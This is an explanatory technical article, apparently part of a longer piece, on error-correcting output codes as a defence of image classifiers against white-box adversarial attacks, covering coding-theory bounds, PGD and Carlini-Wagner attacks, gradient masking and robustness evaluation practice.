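# Error-correcting output codes against white-box attacks: robustness claims, adaptive tests and gradient masking

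## How output codes classify and how a white-box attack works

An error-correcting output code (ECOC) gives each class in a multiclass problem a codeword, which is a string of bits. The classifier predicts each bit separately and then picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted string. Researchers introduced the method in the 1990s to make ordinary classifiers more accurate. Since 2019 they have also tried it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Better attacks in 2020 overturned the strong results of 2019, and later work has focused on redesigned codes and stricter tests.

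### One output per class, or a codeword per class

Most neural networks for image classification have one output for each class. In training, each image has a target vector, called a one-hot encoding, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and a 0 everywhere else. The network's raw outputs are called logits. A softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The network predicts the class with the largest number.

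In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), Dietterich and Bakiri compared this one-per-class scheme with one that gives each class a redundant string of bits. Their codebook is a matrix of zeros and ones with a row per class and a column per output bit. Each column splits the classes into two groups, and a bit classifier learns to tell the groups apart. For instance, in the first column of their 15-bit code for handwritten digits, the even digits have a 1 and the odd digits a 0. The bit classifiers can be separate models or the output units of a single network.

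To classify a new image, one runs all the bit classifiers, joins their outputs into a string and finds the codeword that differs from it in the fewest positions. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance, and the rule that maps predicted bits to a class is the decoder. In their experiments, Dietterich and Bakiri used a softer decoder, which summed the absolute differences between the bit classifiers' predicted probabilities and the bits of each codeword.

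One-hot encoding is also a codebook. In *On the Consistency of Output Code Based Learning Algorithms for Multiclass Learning*, Ramaswamy, Babu and colleagues (2014) write it as a square matrix with +1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, and its decoder picks the class with the largest output. By the standards of coding theory it is a weak code, because any two rows differ in only two positions.

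Suppose a code has minimum Hamming distance d, meaning that every two codewords differ in at least d positions, and e output bits are wrong. The output is then at distance e from the true codeword and at least d − e from every other one, so the true codeword is still the nearest if e is smaller than d/2. The code therefore corrects up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. One-hot coding has d = 2, so it corrects no errors. The 15-bit digit code has d = 7 and corrects errors in any three positions.

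### An eight-bit example

The codewords of a Hadamard code are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. With eight classes, there are eight codewords of eight bits. Any two of them differ in four bits, so the code corrects one wrong bit.

| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 | Bit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
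| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| 3 | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 5 | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 8 | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |

The first bit is the same for every class, so it carries no information. In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) delete this column, which leaves seven bits and the same distance of four. Eight seven-bit codewords cannot all be more than four bits apart, by the Plotkin bound from coding theory.

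When the entries are +1 and −1, the decoder can use correlations instead of distances. It multiplies the output and a codeword bit by bit and adds the eight products. This sum, the correlation, equals 8 minus twice the Hamming distance, so the nearest codeword has the largest correlation. An error-free output for class 1 has correlation 8 with the class 1 codeword and 0 with the other seven.

If bit 2 is wrong, the correlation with class 1 falls to 6. Classes 2, 4, 6 and 8, which have −1 in that position, rise to 2, and classes 3, 5 and 7 drop to −2, so the decoder still returns class 1 by a margin of 4. If bit 3 is also wrong, class 1 ties at 4 with classes 4 and 8, the two with −1 in both positions, and the decoder can only break the tie arbitrarily. A third error, in bit 6, raises class 4 to 6 and lowers class 1 to 2, so the decoder returns class 4.

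The position of the errors also matters. If one of two wrong bits is the constant first bit, class 1 scores 4 and no other class scores above 0. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) gives the number of bit classifiers that an attacker has to fool as ⌊(d − 1)/2 + 1⌋. This is the smallest number that could be enough. In the example it is two, which gives the attacker a tie at best.

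### When bits go wrong together

The guarantee concerns only the number of wrong bits. It is useful if errors are scattered, so that a typical image causes errors in only one or two bit classifiers, but not if a difficult image causes errors in half of them at once. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore wanted distance between the columns of the codebook as well as between its rows. Two identical columns produce bit classifiers that make the same mistakes. So do two complementary columns, because the learning algorithms in question treat 0 and 1 alike. With k classes, excluding the constant column and the complements leaves only 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 columns. For three classes, these are the three columns of the one-per-class code.

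With decision trees, output codes beat the ordinary multiclass method on six of eight datasets. With neural networks, they beat the one-per-class scheme by a statistically significant margin on three of five. On NETtalk, where the program has to work out how English words are pronounced from their spelling, decision trees with an output code got 74.3% of the letters right, against 70.0% for a single multiclass tree and 68.6% for one tree per class. The codes also required far more leaves. For letter recognition, the trees for a 207-bit code had 332,383 leaves in total, while the multiclass tree had 2,353. Dietterich and Bakiri could not say why the method worked so well. All the bit classifiers came from the same algorithm and training data, so one would expect their errors to coincide, but the errors appeared to be nearly independent. They named this as the key open problem.

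Three decades later Kumoi and colleagues calculated, with and without independence, how far a code's error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. They assumed that each bit classifier gives the right log-odds plus random noise. If the noise is independent from bit to bit, a large Hamming distance keeps the excess small, and for suitable codes the excess shrinks exponentially with the distance. On photographs from 256 classes of the ImageNet collection, the shortest possible code, with eight bits and a minimum distance of 1, had an error rate of 87.1%, while a code with distance 508 had 12.8%.

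When part of the noise belongs to a class, it reaches every bit classifier that has this class on its positive side. The benefit of greater Hamming distance then has a limit that no codebook can raise, whatever its length. Kumoi and colleagues saw signs of this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, where a code with 2.5 to 4.5 times the Hamming distance of another had an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher. Their theory deals with the ordinary noise of imperfect training. An attacker who can inspect the network is a worse case, because he can choose errors that coincide.

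### What the attacker knows and may change

An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that is close to an original input x but that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers measure closeness with norms, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ones. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini and Wagner admit that none of these matches human perception exactly.

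The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the norm the test uses. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an L∞ budget of 0.031 lets the attacker change every pixel by about eight of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file, which is hard to see. A budget can be too large for the test to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can recognise.

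In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. Carlini and Wagner argue that this is realistic because an attacker without such access can often train a substitute network, attack it, and use the results against the real target. White-box knowledge also permits an adaptive attack, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues define in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* as an attack designed specifically for the defence under test. A standard attack run with full access to the weights is white-box but not adaptive.

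An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class t. Targeted attacks are harder, so researchers who propose an attack like to show targeted results. Those who propose a defence usually report untargeted results, because a model that resists every untargeted attack also resists the targeted ones. One can carry out an untargeted attack by targeting each wrong class in turn and keeping the success closest to the original input. Carlini and Wagner regard this as more accurate, though it takes more computation.

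Most experiments on output codes use one of three datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes.

### Gradient steps

Attackers mostly use the same tool as people who train networks, a loss function L(x, y) that is meant to be large when the network is wrong about an input x with true label y. To train a network, one computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

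The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step: it moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down, according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and α is the step size. If a step changes a pixel by more than the budget allows, the projection Π moves the pixel back to the limit. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.500, with a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.010, three upward steps bring it to 0.530. A fourth would bring it to 0.540, so the projection moves it back to 0.531. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired class t and decreases the loss instead of increasing it.

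Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget and often restart it from several others, since a single run can end at a low local maximum of the loss. They tried 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the runs ended at different points with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks trained to resist PGD, all with usable gradients, so it does not carry over to a defence that spoils the gradients.

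### What the loss function does for the attacker

Following the gradient increases the loss, so the attack's success depends on how well the loss function measures progress toward misclassification. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. A higher cross-entropy does not always mean that the input is closer to being misclassified. Suppose that a network with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly. The cross-entropy is 0.92, and the classification is still correct. If the network instead gives the true class 0.45 and a single rival 0.50, the classification is wrong even though the cross-entropy is only 0.80. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack may fail even when the attacker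 finds the highest point of the loss.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, usually shortened to C&W, tackles the question from another side. PGD takes the budget as given and looks for the worst input inside it, whereas C&W looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network return the target class t. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

while it keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. (The L2 version uses the squared length of δ.) The second term contains the margin loss

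f(x′) = max( max[Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The difference inside the outer brackets is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. It is positive as long as the target is losing and turns negative once the target is ahead. The number κ says how large a lead the attacker wants. With κ = 0 the loss stops pushing as soon as the target draws level, and the attack can spend its remaining effort on making δ smaller.

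The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the attack changes the image too little to reach the target, and if c is too large, it reaches the target with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of losses, they allowed 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

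Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven losses on undefended networks shows that the attack's success depends heavily on the loss. With the margin loss on the logits, the MNIST attack reached a randomly chosen target class in every case. When they computed the same margin from the softmax probabilities, the success rate on the same network fell to 44% in one version of the attack, and to 18% for the most difficult target class. The rate fell because the softmax probability of a wrong class is so close to zero at the original image that it barely responds to the pixels. For one of their losses, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth there and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both places.

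The margin loss has stayed in use longer than the defences of its time. Mądry and colleagues used it in PGD in place of cross-entropy in 2017, and Philippon and Gagné did the same in 2023 when they tested output codes.

For a network with an output code, the gradient has to pass through the decoder as well. The original decoder picks the nearest codeword by Hamming distance. A tiny change to a pixel normally flips no bit, so the distances stay the same and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Philippon and Gagné therefore replace this decoder with a smooth one that correlates the bit outputs with each codeword, much like the correlation decoder of the 2019 defence. The attacker can also choose, unlike with an ordinary network, whether to compute the loss from the class scores after the decoder or from the raw outputs of the bit classifiers before it.

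### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacks. In adversarial training, each training step first runs an attack such as PGD on the current images and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. A weak inner attack makes a weak defence: at large budgets, networks that they had trained on one-step FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD. The idea has lasted, and in 2023 Philippon and Gagné still counted defences based on adversarial training as the best available.

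### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. Nobody can check every possible image within the budget, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly afterwards. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, so the count includes every image that is really safe. It may also include images on which a better attack would have succeeded, so the measured accuracy is either equal to the true one or higher. Researchers can also try to prove a lower bound, but Carlini and Wagner judged this much harder in practice, and every attempt up to 2016 had needed approximations.

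Results from Mądry and colleagues show that the upper bound on a fixed network's robust accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. On MNIST, with a budget of ε = 0.3, their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and a single start, and 91.8% with 100 steps. With 20 restarts, its accuracy was 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight brightness levels, their network scored 56.1% against the one-step FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20.

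Those gaps are modest because the attack was already a good one. The gap was much larger for defensive distillation, a 2016 defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on such networks. The old attacks had failed on inputs that did have adversarial examples. When a gradient-based attack fails in this way, researchers call it gradient masking.

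## What gradient masking is and how it was diagnosed by 2019

A model that masks its gradients looks robust to PGD, but an attacker can still fool it by finding adversarial examples another way. Researchers developed this idea between 2016 and 2019, mostly by breaking defences that had looked strong.

### From defensive distillation to learned masking

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why attacks on distilled networks failed. Defensive distillation trains two networks with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, and sets T to 1 after training. The second network learns to make its logits about T times larger to compensate for the division, and they stay that large after T is set to 1. With T = 100, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an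 ordinary network.

With logits of this size, the softmax output barely changes when the pixels do. If there are two classes and the true class's logit leads by 5, that class has probability p = 0.993, and the slope of p with respect to the lead is p(1 − p), or about 0.007. If the lead is 500, the slope is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds to zero. The attacker then has no gradient to follow, although the boundary between the classes may be as close as before.

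Carlini and Wagner's remedy was to divide the logits by T again inside the attack. This does not change which logit is largest, so the attack still targets the same classifier. With this and two smaller changes, an existing attack that alters only a few pixels reached its target class for 96.4% of MNIST images, up from 0.45% for the original version. Carlini and Wagner published this attack in July 2016. That same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation stopped both the one-step FGSM and an iterative attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

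Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their attack needed no gradients from the target. They queried the target model for the labels of chosen inputs, trained a substitute network on those labels, ran FGSM on the substitute and gave the altered images to the target. The attack relies on transfer, meaning that adversarial examples made on one model often fool another. Distilled MNIST networks resisted direct FGSM attacks, but examples from the substitute fooled them at every temperature tested. Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation by transfer, using examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence.

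Distillation shrinks the gradient. In other models the gradient is large but points the wrong way, and training can cause this. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied networks trained on images altered by one-step attacks. A network can achieve a low training loss on these images by becoming robust, or by curving its loss surface near each original image so that a single gradient step produces a harmless change.

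Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, had made one-step attacks worse at finding damaging changes to an image. The network's average gradient was larger after adversarial training than in the standard version (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss surface had not gone flat. But one-step and multi-step attacks now pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, down from 0.13. The one-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6%, not far above the 22.0% on unaltered images. When Tramèr and colleagues took a random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8% with the same limit on the total change to the image. Attacks computed on this network were also weaker against undefended networks, so it had not merely become used to one kind of altered image.

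### Masking by design

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned to defences whose construction necessarily spoils the gradient. They called this special case obfuscated gradients, though the two terms have since become largely interchangeable. They distinguished three forms:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
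- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the network or the input.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit, usually because the defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, to see how common obfuscated gradients were. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these seven defenses completely and the other, Defense-GAN, in part.

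| Defence | How it works | Form of masking | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of bits | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | compress, crop or rebuild the image | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | looks for unusual distances to neighbouring inputs | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
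| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off neurons at random | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with the nearest output of an image generator | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
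| Adversarial training | trains on PGD attacks | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on attacks made on an earlier network | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The tests used different perturbation budgets, so the table does not rank the defences. Most CIFAR-10 tests allowed an L∞ change of 0.031, but the test of cascade training allowed only 0.015. Three of the defences can be combined with adversarial training, and the table gives their results without it. The inventors of the local intrinsic dimensionality measure proposed it for studying adversarial examples and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence.

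The two methods without masking both train on adversarial examples. The attacks succeeded against them on many images but could not reduce their accuracy below what the original papers had claimed.

### How to get a usable gradient back

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to handle shattered gradients. A network computes its output in a forward pass, and the attacker then works backwards through the layers to obtain the gradient. With BPDA, the attacker uses the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the component that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that gives similar outputs.

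The simplest case is a defence that first cleans the image with some function g and then classifies it with a network f. Since g is meant to leave an ordinary image almost unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat it as the identity function on the way back:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Replacing the component in both the forward and backward passes would be simpler, but this failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

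Thermometer encoding shows how much the substitute can matter. With ten levels, the pixel value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually changes no bits, so the gradient is zero. The defence was proposed with its own attack for these discrete inputs, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a slope and reduced accuracy to 0%. When the defence also included adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves by itself. The Hamming decoder of an output code shatters the gradient in the same way, so Philippon and Gagné replaced it with a smooth one.

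A randomised defence calls for an average. If t is a random transformation of the image, the attacker wants to change the expected output, and the gradient of an expectation is the expectation of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Against a randomized defense, the attacker can draw several random transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each and average them, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Ten samples per step were enough to reduce the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0%. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible. Its strongest attack used a small fixed set of patterns and left 32.8% accuracy, while averaging over fresh patterns reduced accuracy to 0%.

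The third remedy, reparameterisation, applies when the defence runs a long optimisation on each input. Defense-GAN has a generator G that turns a vector z into an image of a digit. It searches by gradient descent for the z whose image is closest to the input, and classifies G(z). An attacker who differentiates through the whole search gets useless gradients. Athalye and colleagues instead searched over z themselves for a generated image that was close to the original but misclassified, so they had to differentiate through the generator only once. They found such an image every time, and its average distance from the original was 1.46 times that needed to fool an undefended classifier.

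These images would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, because it would leave any image from its own generator unchanged. The real search is imprecise and often changes the images enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45% of the images. The 55% accuracy in the table therefore comes from errors in the search, and the principle behind the defence offers no protection.

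### Five warning signs and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest masking, and cautioned that the list may not cover every case. A well-functioning attack should produce none of them, so any one is good evidence that the attack is failing, because of masking or perhaps a programming error. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the attack works, because a masked model can produce none of them.

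One sign of gradient masking is that one-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can and then correct its course, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss. The adversarially trained Inception v3 does not show this sign, since two gradient steps caused an error rate of 58.3%, compared with 26.6% for one. But a random step followed by one gradient step caused more errors than either, which shows that the model's gradients were still misleading.

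One sign of gradient masking is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones. An attacker with full access to a model can also run any black-box attack, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this test. It had 80% accuracy against its inventors' white-box attack but 67% against examples transferred from another model. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) still described this comparison as the typical way to detect masking. However, the comparison can miss masking if the black-box attack fails too. Randomised models defeat most attacks that estimate a gradient from the model's outputs, so a defence such as stochastic activation pruning could withstand both kinds of attack, even though averaging over the randomness breaks it.

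*Unbounded attacks do not always succeed.* With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Against the strongest version of Defense-GAN, the unbounded C&W attack fooled the classifier less than 5% of the time. However, a 100% success rate is only weak evidence that the attack works when changes must be small. If a model's loss is completely flat near each image and normal farther away, an attack that starts from distant random points could reach 100% success without finding any of the adversarial examples close to the image.

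One sign of gradient masking is that random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Gradient-based attacks use information about where to look, so random sampling should not do better. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. But adversarial examples can be extremely rare among random points and still be easy to reach for an attacker who knows the direction. If they fill one billionth of the allowed region, 100,000 samples will miss them all 99.99% of the time, so a masked model would almost always pass this test.

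*A larger budget does not lower accuracy.* Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall. If accuracy stays high while the budget grows substantially, the attack is probably not making use of the larger budget. This sign is relevant to the accuracy-against-budget curve of the 2019 code defence. However, measured accuracy can fall as the budget grows and still be far too high. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15. When they raised the attack budget from 0.3 to 0.4, the success rate of direct FGSM rose from 10.1% to 43.3%, but examples made on a substitute model succeeded 38.5% and 71.3% of the time at the same two budgets.

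In that last case, the comparison with black-box attacks can show a problem that the budget curve misses, which is a reason to run all five tests. None of them can replace an attack designed for the specific defence.

### What the 2019 checklist asked for

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into advice for anyone who proposes a defence. A defence paper should state exactly what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. It should then report adaptive attacks on the complete system, using a loss function chosen to make that system misclassify. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because other researchers tuned those settings on other defences.

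Much of the checklist deals with whether the attack works properly. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether the success rate still rises, and plotting accuracy against perturbation budget up to the point where the attack succeeds on every image. They ask for at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the predicted class. For transfer attacks, they recommend a substitute model that resembles the defended model as closely as possible. They also suggest running both untargeted attacks, which usually lower the score of the true class, and targeted attacks, which raise the score of another class and sometimes work better in practice.

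Authors should also release their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as testing them.

Another recommendation concerns how to combine several attacks. Papers often reported the average accuracy under each attack separately and took the lowest figure as the model's robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues instead count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The figure to report is

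mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

and the weaker one is

min over a of [ mean over x of f(a(x)) ]

Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 of a ten-image test set, and another fools it on images 7 to 10. Accuracy is 60% under either attack, so that is also the figure for the best single attack. The model classifies only images 5 and 6 correctly under both attacks, so the per-image figure is 20%. A real attacker can try both attacks on each image, which makes 20% the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues say that the two figures are often very close in practice. They can differ widely when attacks fail on different images, which is a particular risk if gradient masking stops one attack and not another.

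Carlini and colleagues called their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected some useless defences to satisfy every item, and noted that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, did not. They also expected the common mistakes to change over time. From 2020, other researchers added automated attack suites and more direct tests of an attack's strength.

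## Why distance between codewords was expected to stop an attacker

The strong results of 2019 came from Verma and Swami's NeurIPS paper, *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, which compared an attack to noise on a communication line. A sender who expects noise picks codewords that differ in many bits, so the receiver can still tell them apart after a few bits have changed. In a classifier, the network's output corresponds to the signal and the adversarial perturbation to the noise.

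Verma and Swami changed an ordinary network's rule for turning logits into probabilities, its codewords, and the way it shares the work of producing its outputs. They argued that these changes would force an attacker to move the logits farther, and therefore to change the pixels more. Their reasoning about the logits is mostly sound, but the inference that moving the logits farther requires larger pixel changes depends on an assumption that may not hold.

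### A decoder with room for doubt

With two classes, softmax gives both of them a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 only if their logits differ by less than 2.2. With more classes, it can split most of the probability between two of them only where their logits are nearly equal, which is a thin layer in the space of all logits. Verma and Swami called this a fatal flaw, because softmax is "certain almost everywhere in logit space". An attacker who pushes the logits across the boundary between two classes will usually reach a region where the network gives a wrong class a high probability.

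Their replacement scores each class by the correlation between the network's output and the codeword of that class:

p(k) = max(σ(z)·Cₖ, 0) / Σᵢ max(σ(z)·Cᵢ, 0)

z is the list of logits, one per output bit, and Cₖ is the codeword of class k. The function σ maps each logit into a fixed range, and the dot means correlation. For codewords of +1s and −1s, σ is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which ranges from −1 to 1, and taking the maximum with 0 prevents negative probabilities. For codewords of 0s and 1s, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the maximum is unnecessary.

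Two classes with one-hot codewords are enough to compare the rules. The table gives the probability of class 2 as an attacker changes the logits of a class 1 image from their starting values of 4 and −4.

| Logits (class 1, class 2) | What the attacker changed | Softmax | Logistic decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −4 | nothing | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 4, 8 | raised the second logit | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| −4, 8 | raised the second and lowered the first | 1.00 | 0.98 |
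| −8, −4 | lowered the first logit | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The second and third rows illustrate why Verma and Swami concluded that an attacker has to both raise one logit and lower the other. Raising only one makes softmax confidently wrong but leaves the new decoder undecided. The last row is an exception because the logistic function is nearly the same as eᶻ when both logits are well below zero, so the decoder behaves like softmax again.

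With one-hot codewords, both rules in the table predict the same class for given logits, because the logistic function preserves order. The new decoder changes only the confidence of the prediction. Robust accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, so any gain in it has to come from the codewords or from what the network learns in training.

With Hadamard codewords, an output that matches one codeword exactly has correlation 0 with all the others, so the decoder gives the matching class probability 1. Verma and Swami chose orthogonal codewords partly to get this property. In the eight-bit example above, an error in bit 2 leaves class 1 with correlation 6 and four rivals with correlation 2. The decoder replaces the negative correlations of the other three with 0. The probability of class 1 is then 6/(6 + 4 × 2) = 6/14, or about 0.43, and each of the four rivals has probability 0.14. If bit 2 is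 undecided, with a tanh output of 0, the probability of class 1 is 7/11, or about 0.64. An error in the constant first bit leaves the probability of class 1 at 1.

A longer code does not remove this sensitivity. If P classes share a P-bit Hadamard code, one wrong bit reduces the probability of the true class to (P − 2)/(2P − 2), which is 0.48 for 32 bits and stays below one half for any P. The classifier becomes much less confident but gives the same answer, because at 32 bits each of the true class's 16 rivals has a probability of only 0.03.

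### Codewords almost as far apart as possible

With one-hot coding, an attacker can cause an error by changing a single logit enough. Verma and Swami wanted a classifier that tolerates changes to several logits. *JMA* (2024), which proposes a targeted attack, likewise describes a coded classifier as "supposedly more difficult to attack" because its decision depends on many logits in a complicated way.

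Plotkin's bound limits how far apart M codewords of N bits can be. Consider one column of the codebook. If it has a ones and M − a zeros, it separates a(M − a) pairs of classes, which is at most M²/4. All N columns together separate at most NM²/4 pairs, counting a pair once for every column in which it differs. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the average distance is at most NM/(2(M − 1)), and the minimum distance cannot exceed the average:

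d ≤ ⌊ (N/2) · M/(M − 1) ⌋

For ten classes, the minimum distance between codewords can be at most 8 with 16 bits, 17 with 32 bits and 35 with 64 bits. Hadamard codes have distances of 8, 16 and 32, so little room for improvement remains. The paper's NeurIPS 2019 meta-reviewer pointed out that its distance bound was equivalent to Plotkin's and asked for a correction, and the final version credits Plotkin.

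### Four networks for all the bits

Verma and Swami recognized that the distance gives less protection when bits go wrong together, writing that correlated errors "reduce the effective Hamming distance between codewords". An ordinary network computes all its outputs from the same last hidden layer, so a change that disturbs one output is likely to disturb others. They therefore divided the bits among several networks with no shared weights. Each network also learned a different set of class splits, which they considered enough to make the networks diverse.

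For Hadamard codes, each network outputs a quarter of the bits, so there are four networks whatever the length of the code, and each outputs 16 bits in the 64-bit model. The sizes of the CIFAR-10 models are consistent with a fixed number of networks, because the 16-, 32- and 64-bit models all have 2,003,456 weights plus 19,625 per output bit.

A Hadamard code of N bits has a distance of N/2, so its decoder can fail once N/4 bits are wrong. Each network produces N/4 bits, so an attacker who flipped every output of one network could at best force a tie, and only if the correct codeword and another codeword differed in all of those bits. Lengthening the code does not change the proportion of bits that must be wrong. Philippon and Gagné later tried a separate network for every bit.

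### From logits to pixels

The attacker changes pixels, so a distance between logits matters only if it requires a larger change to the image. Verma and Swami made the connection with the Jacobian J, a matrix that contains the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel. For a small change δx to the input, the logits change by about J·δx, and therefore

‖δz‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · ‖δx‖

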